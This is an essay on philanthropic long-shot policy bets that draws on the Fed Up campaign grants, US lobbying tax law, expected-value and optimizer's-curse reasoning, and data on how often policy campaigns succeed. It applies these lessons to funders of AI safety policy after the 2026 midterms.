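# Philanthropic long-shot policy bets: lessons for funders of AI safety

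## What a long-shot policy bet is and how foundations may pay for one

Charitable foundations usually fund things they can describe in advance, such as a clinic or a scholarship. Some also fund attempts to change what governments do, through research, public campaigning, lawsuits or talks with officials. A long-shot policy bet is money given to a campaign for a law, ruling or official policy when the funder thinks the campaign will probably fail. Donors make these bets because one government decision can reach millions of people, so a small chance of influencing it may be worth more than a certain but modest result. Hits-based giving applies this idea to a whole portfolio, in which the funder expects most projects to fail and a few very large successes to make up for the rest.

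Two uses of $1 million show how a long-shot policy bet differs from paying for a service. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar. In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2013) estimated that GiveWell's top charity could add a year of life for about $80. At that price, $1 million buys roughly 12,500 years of life. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the charity could still count the people it reaches, and another dollar would still buy a little more of the same thing.

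In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the large US grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave $1 million to Fed Up, a campaign run by the Center for Popular Democracy (CPD), a progressive advocacy group. Fed Up wanted the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep interest rates low for longer and choose the heads of its regional banks more openly. In its published reasoning, *Center for Popular Democracy Fed Up Campaign 2016* (2016), Open Philanthropy called an effect on monetary policy "relatively unlikely" but probably very valuable if it happened. It also thought the grant might backfire by provoking people who wanted higher rates to organise better, a kind of risk that health charities rarely face when they treat patients.

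### Choosing, sustaining and evaluating

A funder of such a campaign has to choose it, decide whether to keep paying while it loses, and eventually judge what effect the money had. The Fed Up grants illustrate all three decisions.

Good Ventures, a foundation working with GiveWell, made the first grant in 2014, giving $100,000 towards a budget of around $1 million. The case in GiveWell's *CPD Full Employment Campaign Grant* (2014) rested on two premises, neither of which GiveWell thought sufficient alone: the economy still had enough idle workers to justify low rates, and the pressure on the Fed was lopsided. Most outside advocacy came from business and finance, and most popular campaigning came from people who wanted tighter money. CPD's was the only proposal GiveWell had found that pushed the other way. The grant was also a way to learn, since an early funder could watch the campaign closely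 and find out whether this neglected area held more projects worth funding. GiveWell also listed ways it might be wrong, including about the economics, on which experts disagreed.

It is hard to tell from an unpromising start whether a grant will succeed. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes small early grants to groups campaigning for looser housing rules, which had not seemed "especially propitious". They were enough to make Coefficient Giving the largest funder of a movement that now seems to be gaining ground. But funders tell this kind of story about the grants that worked, and many other unpromising grants presumably never succeeded.

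Fed Up received money every year from 2014 to 2018, and Open Philanthropy then added $600,000 over two years. By then the job market had improved and the funder was less sure that interest rates ought to stay low. It renewed its support because it wanted the campaign to exist "through the next recession", when advocacy might be most useful and its effect easiest to judge.

That is a bet on a policy window, a short period in which a change that was blocked becomes possible, often after an election, a ruling or a crisis. Officials can leave a settled policy alone in a quiet year, but in a crisis they have to act quickly and are more likely to turn to proposals and people they already know. Nobody can choose when the window opens, and a group that ran out of money two years earlier cannot use it, so a funder has to accept some years without a win if the group is to be there in time. This reasoning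 can excuse any number of renewals, because if the real test is always the next crisis, nothing before then counts as failure. A funder who relies on it should decide in advance what would make it stop.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote down the questions it would use to evaluate Fed Up. They were whether the campaign could build lasting relationships with policymakers and keep the attention of the press, whether it seemed to affect decisions on interest rates, and whether, in a recession, there would be evidence that it had affected the Fed's response. Meetings and press coverage are easy to count, and the campaign had beaten expectations on both in 2015, but Open Philanthropy doubted that the campaign had meaningfully shifted policymakers' views. For the best evidence, the funder thought it might read the transcripts of the Fed's 2016 rate-setting meetings to see whether members mentioned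 what workers had told them. The transcripts were not due out until 2022, too late to inform decisions about renewing the funding.

### What each kind of money may buy

In the United States, what a donor may pay for depends on the legal form of the organisation that spends the money, and four forms are relevant here.

| Channel | Lobbying for laws | Elections | Donor's tax deduction | Donors' names public |
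|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Taxed at 20 percent or more | No | Yes | Yes |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Limited | No | Yes | No |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Unlimited | Yes, if not its main activity | Generally no | No |
| Super PAC | Limited | Unlimited, but independent of candidates | No | Yes, though the named donor may be another organisation |

The numbers 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) refer to paragraphs of the federal tax code. Private foundations and public charities both fall under 501(c)(3), but a private foundation gets its money from few sources, typically one family or company, while a public charity has to show broader support.

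Tax law defines "lobbying" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024) describes it as trying to influence legislation, either by approaching legislators or by urging the public to do so. It covers ballot measures and, apparently, Senate confirmations. It generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and contact with courts or executive agencies about anything other than legislation. Charitable money can therefore fund most of a lawsuit or a campaign aimed at a regulator. This probably explains how the Fed Up grants were divided, since the campaign's main target was a central bank. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.2 million for CPD, the charity, and, under the same rationale, only $100,000 for CPD Action, its 501(c)(4) affiliate. A campaign for an act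 of Congress could not rely so heavily on grants to the charity.

Private foundations face the tightest rules. A foundation that pays for lobbying owes a tax of 20 percent of the amount, and another 100 percent if it does not correct the expenditure in time. A manager who knowingly approved the payment can also owe tax personally. But a foundation may still support charities that lobby. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, general operating support, which a charity may spend as it sees fit, is not taxable if the foundation has not earmarked it for lobbying, even if the charity later lobbies with it. For a grant tied to one project, the law firm Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying overview for private foundations* says the project's non-lobbying budget must be larger than the grant. If a project costs $1 million, including $200,000 for lobbying, a foundation can safely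 give $700,000. Foundations may also pay for discussion of broad social problems, including problems that are the subject of a bill, if it does not cover the merits of the bill itself.

A public charity may lobby, but by default lobbying must be "no substantial part" of its activities. This test has no fixed threshold, and courts have found that charities spending between 5 and 20 percent on lobbying met it. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out a formula that a charity can elect instead. The formula allows lobbying expenditure of 20 percent of the first $500,000 of annual charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the remainder, up to $1 million. Venable's *Lobbying* (June 2026), a law firm's guide, gives the same ceiling. Appeals to the public to press legislators have a lower ceiling of $250,000. The charity pays a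 25 percent tax on any excess, and it risks its tax exemption if it normally spends more than one and a half times the limit over several years. A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling at a budget of $17 million, so one with a budget of $100 million can spend only 1 percent of it on lobbying. Even so, the formula is often generous compared with the uncertain default, and Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had elected it.

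Beyond that ceiling a campaign needs a 501(c)(4). Such a group may lobby without limit for its social welfare purpose, and may do nothing else. It may also back candidates as long as that is not its primary activity, though this limit has become less clear. Steptoe's *The state of play for 501(c)(4)s*, another law firm's guide, reports that a federal court found the tax agency's standard for political activity unconstitutionally vague, in a ruling that binds only that case, and that Congress has barred the agency from writing a new one. Donors generally get no tax deduction for their gifts. Foundations face a more serious obstacle, because a private foundation may give to a 501(c)(4) only if it supervises how the group uses the money, and it still owes the tax if the money pays for lobbying. The most useful dollars for passing a law therefore have to come mainly from living donors, companies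 or other groups rather than from large foundation endowments.

Super PACs are political committees that spend money to influence who holds office. They may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions. The Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals and federal contractors as prohibited donors. A super PAC may spend everything it raises on advertisements for or against a candidate, but it may not give money to the candidate or coordinate its spending with the campaign. Charities and foundations may not contribute to super PACs.

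A campaign for a new federal law can easily need all four kinds of organization. A foundation funds the research that works out what the law should do, and charities publish it, teach it and do a little lobbying. Once there is a bill, a 501(c)(4) does the sustained lobbying, and a super PAC tries to protect the legislators who voted for it. Money cannot move freely between these organizations, so a funder with only one kind of money has to find partners with the others.

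### Three meanings of success

People who call a policy campaign a success may mean that the policy changed, that the money changed it, or that the change did good. In his survey of philanthropy's record, Karnofsky counted only a causal effect on policy as success and treated whether that effect was good as a separate question. Each of the three claims needs its own evidence, as the case of the Fed shows.

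Policy changes are usually on record. In 2020, for example, the Fed revised its strategy statement to refer to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level instead of "deviations". Observers widely read this as a promise to cut rates more readily when jobs were scarce, which is close to what Fed Up wanted. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* describes the new wording and its removal in 2025, so if this was a victory, it lasted about five years.

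A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. The Fed's later decision resembled what Fed Up had demanded, but resemblance alone is weak evidence of impact, and the Fed had its own reasons, including years of inflation below its 2 percent target. Open Philanthropy had a better argument that Fed Up influenced a smaller decision. In January 2015, two months after the campaign met Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, the Fed announced a Community Advisory Council. Open Philanthropy had no direct evidence of a link, but it thought Fed Up was very likely responsible because of the timing, the language of the announcement and the lack of anyone else asking for such a council. The last reason is the strongest because it bears on what would have happened otherwise, though Open Philanthropy was still judging its own grantee.

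A grant's apparent value can depend heavily on how much of the change would have happened without it. Karnofsky gives a rough calculation for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health funder that spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use. If its work cut the number of smokers by 10 million, it spent $70 per person. If nine in ten of those people would have stopped or never started anyway, because of taxes, lawsuits or changing habits, it spent $700 for each person whose behavior it changed. Karnofsky had not checked the underlying figures and offered the calculation only as an illustration.

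A campaign may succeed in changing policy without the change doing good. Inflation passed 2 percent in March 2021 and peaked at 7.1 percent in June 2022. The economists Romer and Romer (2024) note that the Fed waited a full year after March 2021 to raise rates, under guidance that its officials had tied to the new framework. The advocacy group Employ America argues in *In defense of the 2020 Fed framework's emphasis on full employment* that the inflation came from historically unusual shocks, some of which the Fed could not have foreseen, and that blaming the commitment to jobs "misses the mark". Evidence about who influenced the Fed would not resolve this economic disagreement. Open Philanthropy had faced a milder form of the same problem. It thought the goal of opening up the choice of regional bank presidents was more likely to succeed than the goal on interest rates, but it had little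 idea how much good opening up that choice would do.

### AI safety funders in late 2026

These questions are unusually urgent for people who fund work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, because money and public attention have arrived together. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs as of 6 November. Groups that favour safety rules or populist limits on the industry spent $44.4 million of it, and their opponents spent $27.9 million. She also cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though the question didn't separate the two. New fortunes made in AI may add much more money. The midterm elections may have opened a policy window, and they also prompted many claims about what money had achieved. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost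 in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and that Public First, a group on the other side, called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that the two industries' super PACs won every safe race they entered, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Some of the winners on the safety side would also have won without help, and donors have to decide where to give next before anyone has worked out which ones.

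## The expected-value argument for funding likely failures

Donors who must give before anyone knows what the previous round of funding achieved need a reason to fund a campaign they expect to lose. Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known one in his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, written when he ran Open Philanthropy. Suppose a foundation can spend $1 million on a project that will certainly prevent 500 early deaths, or on one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky counted these as equally good, because each prevents 500 deaths in expectation. If the risky project could prevent 6,000 deaths, a funder who agrees with him should choose it, even though it would still have a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing.

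Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy has odds like these, and his main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded early work on the contraceptive pill that could not have gone ahead without her $40,000, according to an interview with Karnofsky, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Conservative donors spent years building a legal movement without being able to predict the results. Karnofsky also thought foundations were well placed to look for successes on this scale, since they need neither votes nor profits.

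A funder can't use the stories to estimate how many failures to expect for each success, because that would require a count that included forgotten campaigns. Two of the three are also about scientific research, and a discovery is harder to undo than a law. Karnofsky chose them for the size of their effects and left open whether the effects were good.

Much of the essay is about habits he thought funders should drop. He did not want to demand strong evidence in advance, because it usually exists only where someone has already spent a lot. A funder who waits for it will tend to arrive late. He wanted to know what experts thought without deferring to them, though he took it as a bad sign if no expert agreed. He also worried that staff would avoid a good grant because it was hard to defend in writing, so Open Philanthropy had them make their case internally, and other people wrote the public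 explanation after the decision. He accepted some risk of living in a bubble. He shared a house with friends from effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and he thought he would lose too much by refusing their advice on grants.

Karnofsky's alternative was mostly a way of finding people to trust. He thought a funder should pick causes that are important, neglected and open to progress, hire or befriend someone who knows the field deeply, and let that person decide with little interference. It should also support strong leaders with few conditions, find out why other funders have stayed away, and consider the best and worst plausible outcomes. Each grant needed approval from only two people, Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, one of the donors. Karnofsky admitted that outsiders would often think such a funder overconfident and underinformed,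 and that they would sometimes be right. The approach relies on the private judgement of a few well-informed people instead of public evidence, so it works only if they can tell good long shots from bad ones.

### What a funder has to estimate

The argument fits on one line:

net value = (rise in probability of success caused by the grant × value of success) − cost − expected harm

A funder might give $10 million to a campaign for a law that would be worth $1 billion to the public. If the grant raises the chance of passage from 10 to 15 percent, its expected value is $50 million, five times its cost. If it raises the chance only to 10.5 percent, its expected value is $5 million, half its cost. The grant breaks even at a rise of one percentage point. If it also carries a 2 percent chance of provoking a backlash that costs $500 million, the expected harm is $10 million, and the grant has to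 add two points to break even.

These two grants look the same from the outside because the bill and the staff are the same, and the campaign will probably lose either way. Even afterwards, the funder learns only whether the law passed, not what its chance of passing would have been without the money.

Open Philanthropy's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) gives some evidence of how well grantmakers judge probabilities. It covers 743 forecasts that staff attached to grants and later marked true or false. For the events they thought least likely, the average forecast was 6 percent, and 12 percent of them happened. That six-point error is bigger than the gap between the good grant and the bad one above. It favours long shots, since unlikely events happened more often than staff expected. Events rated above 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though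 there were just eight of them.

In between, the forecasts were reasonably well calibrated: events given a certain probability happened about that often. Staff were much worse at giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that did not. They scored 0.037 on that measure, which runs from 0 to 0.25 in a case like this, where higher is better. Most forecasts had taken them seconds or minutes, so more effort might help. But the questions were also fairly easy, such as whether a grantee would hire staff on time or whether the funder would want to renew. Estimating how many percentage points a grant added to the chance of a law passing is much harder, and nobody can ever check the answer.

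### Twenty bets, or one bet placed twenty times

A funder that cannot judge one grant well may still hope that results will average out over many grants. Suppose it backs campaigns that have no chance without its money and a 5 percent chance with it, and that their outcomes are independent. The chance that 20 such campaigns all fail is 0.95^20, or 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance of at least one success. With 45 campaigns that chance reaches 90 percent, but at $10 million each they cost $450 million, more than most foundations will ever spend on policy. If each campaign's true chance is 0.5 percent, 20 campaigns give less than a 10 percent chance of any success, and reaching 90 percent takes 460 campaigns and $4.6 billion.

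Political campaigns are rarely independent. Suppose all 20 need the same party to win the next election, which has a 25 percent chance, and each then has a 20 percent chance of success. Every campaign still has a 5 percent chance overall, and the funder can still expect one success on average. But the chance of at least one success is now about 25 percent, and adding campaigns cannot raise it above 25 percent. If the party does win, the funder can expect about four successes.

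The two portfolios have the same expected value, but in practice there are good reasons to prefer the independent one. Four wins in the same year may overlap, so the fourth adds little. A foundation whose grants all fail because of one election may close the programme before the next one, and it will have learned little about whether its choices were sound. Funders can reduce this risk by backing some work that depends on state governments, courts or agencies, and some that could succeed under either party.

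### Why the most promising estimate is usually too high

So far the probabilities have been given, but a real funder has to estimate them. If the funder picks the proposals that look best, it will tend to overestimate their value, even if each estimate is fair. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three will average 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten worthless options, the figure is 1.54. A funder whose estimates are typically off by $20 million would overvalue the best-looking of three equally good grants by $17 million on average.

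Expected disappointment is smaller when the options truly differ in value, though the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first thought. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they reported that an error in their simulation had made the expected disappointment too small. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, not 0.22, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

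Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for grants of its kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is rough:

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × typical value

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

Suppose that $10 million policy grants typically produce $5 million of benefit, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and that staff estimate that a new one will produce $50 million. How much weight the estimate deserves depends on how wrong such estimates tend to be, also measured as a standard deviation.

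| Typical error in the estimate | Weight on the estimate (w) | Adjusted benefit | After the $10 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.5 | $27.5 million | +$17.5 million |
| $20 million | 0.2 | $14 million | +$4 million |
| $30 million | 0.1 | $9.5 million | −$0.5 million |

The adjustment can also change which grant ranks first. A better-understood proposal with an estimate of $30 million and a typical error of $10 million has an adjusted value of $17.5 million, higher than that of the $50 million estimate in the second row. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, advised ranking options by their adjusted values.

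Karnofsky had already made this case five years before his essay on hits. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he argued that most people who try to adjust their estimates downwards do not adjust them nearly enough. Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula for him. Karnofsky's example was a website that ranks beers. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews with an average score, so that three five-star ratings cannot put an unknown beer at the top. He believed the site had once used more than ten, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it cut the number.

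A charity evaluator has a harder task, because nobody knows how good the average policy grant is or which grants to include in the average. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) raises this kind of objection against philanthropists who think the formula has solved their problem. The numbers in the table above are invented, and a funder's own numbers would be little better. The direction of the adjustment still holds, as does the advice to be most suspicious of a rough estimate that ranks first.

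Karnofsky's two essays conflict at a deeper level. The formula assumes that the true values of grants follow a bell curve, on which enormous values practically never occur, while hits-based giving assumes they do. Suppose staff think a grant is worth 100 times the typical one, but could easily be wrong by the full amount. If true values vary only by about as much as the typical grant is worth, the adjusted value is barely above typical. If they vary by factors of ten, and the estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, the same formula applied to logarithms gives 10 times the typical value. So whether to chase hits depends heavily on how much the true values of grants vary, which a funder cannot learn from its own hopeful estimates.

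### Losing streaks and harmful wins

A funder who expects nineteen grants in twenty to fail can see nineteen failures as the plan working, so critics can fairly ask what result would count against it. A long run of failures would be some evidence. Twenty failures in a row happen 36 percent of the time if each campaign has a 5 percent chance of success, and 90 percent of the time if each has a 0.5 percent chance. Such a run should multiply the odds of the pessimistic estimate, relative to the optimistic one, by about two and a half. Forty-five failures in a row should multiply them by eight, but at $10 million a grant, that evidence would cost $450 million.

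Forecasts of earlier steps are easier to test. Staff can predict that a bill will find a sponsor by June, or that an agency will take up a proposal, and learn within months whether they were right. Prieto shows that a funder can keep a record of such forecasts, but also that the record can easily weaken. The people who made the predictions usually scored them too, and 487 predictions that were due still had no score. Judging a whole set of bets together, which evaluators call spread betting, helps only if the funder wrote down its expected success rate beforehand.

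A policy win can also do harm, so the value of success in the formula has to be an average over the ways a law might turn out, weighted by their probability. Suppose a funder thinks a law has a 70 percent chance of bringing $1 billion of benefit and a 30 percent chance of doing $1 billion of damage. Success is then worth $400 million, and the $10 million grant has to raise the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points to break even, instead of one.

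Karnofsky's answer was to examine the worst plausible case closely, seek out the best counterarguments, and follow ordinary rules of honesty however good the cause. He told Wiblin and Harris that philanthropy had changed the world "for the better and for the worse". But his other advice removes some protection, because a funder that does not defer to experts and takes much of its advice from friends has fewer people to tell it that a law it favours is a bad idea.

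A harmful project is also more likely to be funded when more funders consider it. If nine foundations turn it down and a tenth accepts, the project still gets its money, probably from a foundation that misjudged it. Karnofsky saw part of this danger when he warned that a project may be neglected for good reasons. Funding a political campaign may also lead opponents to spend more, a risk Open Philanthropy took with the Fed Up campaign.

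### Very small chances

A tiny chance of a large enough prize has a higher expected value than any certain good. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any modest sure gain, some prize is big enough to make the gamble better. In its example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one life for certain or fund speculative physics research with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes the equivalent view for disasters, that a tiny chance of something extreme enough is worse than a bad outcome that is certain.

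Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He also gives a step-by-step argument, which he credits to Nicholas Beckstead. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives at a slightly lower probability seems better again. After about 4.6 million such steps, the chance of saving anybody is below 1 percent, and the steps can continue forever. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps, and hold that at that point no increase in the number of lives saved could make up for cutting the probability by one part in a million.

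Wilkinson admits that some people will happily refuse. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that they have a reason to, because each person lives only once and will not gamble enough times for the results to average out. Wilkinson answers that this may be true of someone's own life, but the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, and the results can average out across all of them. Christian Tarsney, as summarized in the forum post *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, defends a middle position in which some of these gambles cannot be ranked against sure gains, so a person need not be fanatical or reject fanaticism.

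Ordinary policy bets do not depend on this dispute. A rise of one or five percentage points is far larger than the probabilities that trouble philosophers, and ignoring a 1 percent chance is a mistake. The dispute starts to matter when the aim is to prevent human extinction. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), Karnofsky described a rough estimate that research on faster vaccines and treatments would cost $245 trillion for each extinction it prevented. At that price, $10 million buys about a one in 24 million chance of preventing extinction. He called the analysis very questionable. On that estimate, the cost is about $35,000 per expected death prevented, counting only the 7 billion or so people then alive, so the case does not depend on counting trillions of future people.

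If a funder counts future people, a guess about how many there will be determines the rest of the calculation. Karnofsky responded by dividing the money into buckets based on different assumptions, so that no single guess would decide where all of it went. Open Philanthropy calls this worldview diversification. It is a compromise, and anyone who is sure of one set of assumptions will think part of the money is wasted.

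He had also offered a reply that doesn't dispute the philosophy. In GiveWell's 2011 post, he considered a claim that some action is worth X, when the typical action is worth 0 and true values have a standard deviation of 1. If the claim is so rough that its standard error is also about X, the shrinkage formula gives an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so the larger claim ends up worth less. Wilkinson's donor is given the probability as part of the example, whereas real funders hear a large number from someone with a theory and have to decide how far to believe it.

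### Wanting to be the one who made the difference

Some donors accept the expected-value argument and still don't want to spend their lives on grants that will probably achieve nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this preference is at odds with simply wanting the world to go well. They imagine a donor, Mustafa, choosing between two health charities, each of which he thinks has a 50 percent chance of doing no good. If he splits his gift, the chance that he achieves nothing falls to perhaps 25 percent, even though giving it all to the slightly better charity would do more good on average. Mustafa would be splitting the gift out of caution about his own impact. A donor who is cautious about how the world goes may well want to spend more on preventing disasters, however small the chance that their own money makes the difference.

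A coin toss illustrates the conflict. If the donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. One grant adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or slightly more than 20. Both grants have the same chance of ending at 10, but the second has a better top result, so a donor who cares only about the world should choose it. A donor who hates the thought of making no difference will choose the first. The second grant is like a campaign that is useless if the friendly party wins the election and vital if it loses.

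Greaves and colleagues do not claim that such preferences are always wrong, and they discuss whether wanting one's life to be meaningful could justify them. *Better difference-making views* proposes versions that avoid some of Greaves and colleagues' objections, for example by dropping the comparison with doing nothing. But most versions of that change could support risky bets even more strongly than plain expected value does, so they may not help a cautious donor. A foundation may also need an occasional visible win to keep its board and staff. The expected-value estimate can include the risk of losing them, along with the other downsides of failure.

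The strongest case against this kind of caution is that two cautious donors can together do worse than two who take risks. Greaves and colleagues imagine Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe project that saves two lives and does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will work. If both donors play safe because they dislike the risk of achieving nothing, together they save four lives and do some harm. If both take the risk, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. Two foundations could be in much the same position before an election if one is considering a campaign that can succeed only under Democrats and the other a campaign that can succeed only under Republicans. Each grant looks like a gamble on its own, but if the foundations plan together, they can be sure that one of the campaigns will have a chance.

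## How often policy campaigns succeed

To estimate how much a grant would raise a campaign's chance of success, a funder first needs a rough idea of that chance. The usual starting point is the base rate, or the share of similar campaigns that succeed. Counts that include failed campaigns are hard to find, because journalists mostly write about lobbying that worked, and political scientists have often studied proposals that came close to a final vote, by which time most ideas have dropped out.

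Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this problem. The five political scientists drew organisations at random from the regular reports that US law requires lobbying organisations to file, with busier organisations more likely to be chosen. They asked a staff lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal issue they had dealt with, however minor. The 98 issues ranged from trade relations with China to what Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, pays social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

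| What happened to the policy | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

When a policy change was significant, the people pushing for it usually got most or all of what they wanted, as when Congress normalised trade with China. Modest changes gave them only part of it. For example, health professionals who wanted standard insurance to cover hearing tests for infants got 22 small grants to states instead.

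Policy changed on 40 of the 98 issues, or 41 percent, within four years. In the synopsis of their book, Baumgartner and colleagues describe this as 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failing to change policy. But they counted issues, not campaigns, and most issues have a campaign on each side. Where nothing changed, the defenders of the existing policy won. On 22 issues, groups that wanted change also fought each other over which change to make. Campaigns for one particular change must therefore have succeeded somewhat less than 41 percent of the time.

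The sample probably undercounts lawsuits and purely regulatory disputes, because the lobbyists dealt mainly with Congress. It also combines everyone who lobbies, from drug companies to citizens' groups, so it gives no separate success rate for campaigns with philanthropic funding.

### Money and time

Money was a poor predictor of which side would win. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the opposing sides on eight measures, including lobbying budgets, campaign contributions and allies in government. On each measure, the side with the advantage won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, and none of these rates differed reliably from 50 percent.

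One reason is that a strong push for change tends to attract strong opponents, so most fights were fairly even. Another is that existing policy reflects earlier fights, and a wealthy group may be defending what it won years ago. Money seemed to matter more in the few lopsided fights. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where the challengers had a large advantage in resources, and stayed the same on six of the seven where the defenders had one.

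Baumgartner and colleagues used a statistical model of the same data to roughly estimate the effect. They compared challengers at the 20th and 80th percentiles of resources relative to their opponents. The chance of at least modest change within two years rose from 17 percent for the first group to 32 percent for the second. For defenders, the chance of keeping the policy rose from 76 to 94 percent across the same range. After four years, the advantage of better-resourced challengers had nearly disappeared. These are correlations, and groups put more money into fights they think they can win, which would make money look more effective than it is.

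The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page seem to have found the opposite of what Baumgartner and colleagues found, but both can be right. Gilens and Page recorded where 30 leading interest groups and the ten top lobbying industries stood on more than 2,000 policy questions. Those positions predicted the outcome much better than public opinion did, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). Gilens and Page were comparing organised groups with the general public, while Baumgartner and colleagues were comparing organised groups with each other. If both are right, a cause that has public sympathy but no organisation may gain more from a foundation's money than a cause that already has a well-staffed coalition.

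*Informational Lobbying*, a later research review published as a forum post, assigns a confidence level to each conclusion: 85 percent that lobbying can shift policy at all, 80 percent that richer groups are generally no more likely to win than poorer opponents, and 70 percent that a dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for it. A funder who only wants to stop a bad bill therefore starts with much better odds than one trying to pass a bill.

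Four years may also be too short a test. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested that the success rate might have passed 50 percent if the researchers had followed the issues for longer. That is plausible but far from certain. Of the 68 issues that had not changed after two years, ten (about 15 percent) changed in the next two. If 15 percent of the remaining issues changed every two years, more than half of the original 98 would have changed within eight years. But the rate had already halved from 31 percent in the first two years, and if it kept halving, about half the issues would never change. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, have revisited the same issues to see whether the winners are still the winners.

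### Bills and ballot measures

Counting bills gives a far lower figure. According to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026), members of the current Congress had introduced 17,500 bills by 2 December 2026, and 149 had become law, almost 0.9 percent. About 87 percent had not got out of committee. The final rate will probably be higher, because Congress passes many laws in its last weeks. The previous Congress had passed 137 laws at the same point, and LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* shows that by the end it had completed 275 of the 19,315 measures introduced, or 1.4 percent.

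A rate of 1 percent understates how often most serious campaigns succeed. Legislators introduce many bills without expecting them to pass, and one proposal may appear as several bills, in both chambers and again in later years. It may also become law as part of a bigger bill while its own bill sits in committee. But the rate also counts laws that only rename buildings or authorise commemorative coins, which inflates it. *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (DeSilver, 2026) separates these ceremonial laws from substantial ones for this reason. The bill count is a fair starting point for a proposal that has only a sponsor, while Baumgartner and colleagues' figures suit one that somebody is already paid to work on.

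Ballot measures bypass the legislature, and their results can depend almost entirely on the subject. Voters in dozens of states considered 146 statewide measures in the 2026 midterm cycle (Treisman 2026, *Where voters stand on state ballot measures*). An average success rate across measures on guns, abortion and wealth taxes would be little help in predicting the next campaign on any of them. On 3 November, the side that wanted limits on data centres won 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Results on same-sex marriage were also lopsided in 2004, when 11 states passed bans by an average of 70 percent to 30 (Bridgespan Group, *Marriage Equality*).

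Funders can't apply the success rate from either set of results to other campaigns. The 41 votes took place on the same day and concerned the same grievance, so they are closer to one result than to 41 independent ones. Campaigners are also more likely to go to the ballot when they expect to win.

### Collections of successes

Philanthropists more often learn from success stories than from data on how often campaigns succeed. The best-known set of stories is the Casebook that accompanies *The Foundation: A Great American Secret*, which describes 100 of the "highest-achieving" foundation initiatives since 1900. Karnofsky (2012) reviewed all of them in *Philanthropy's Success Stories* and found 14 especially impressive. Nine of those 14 were among the 22 initiatives from before 1950, and only five were among the 78 later ones.

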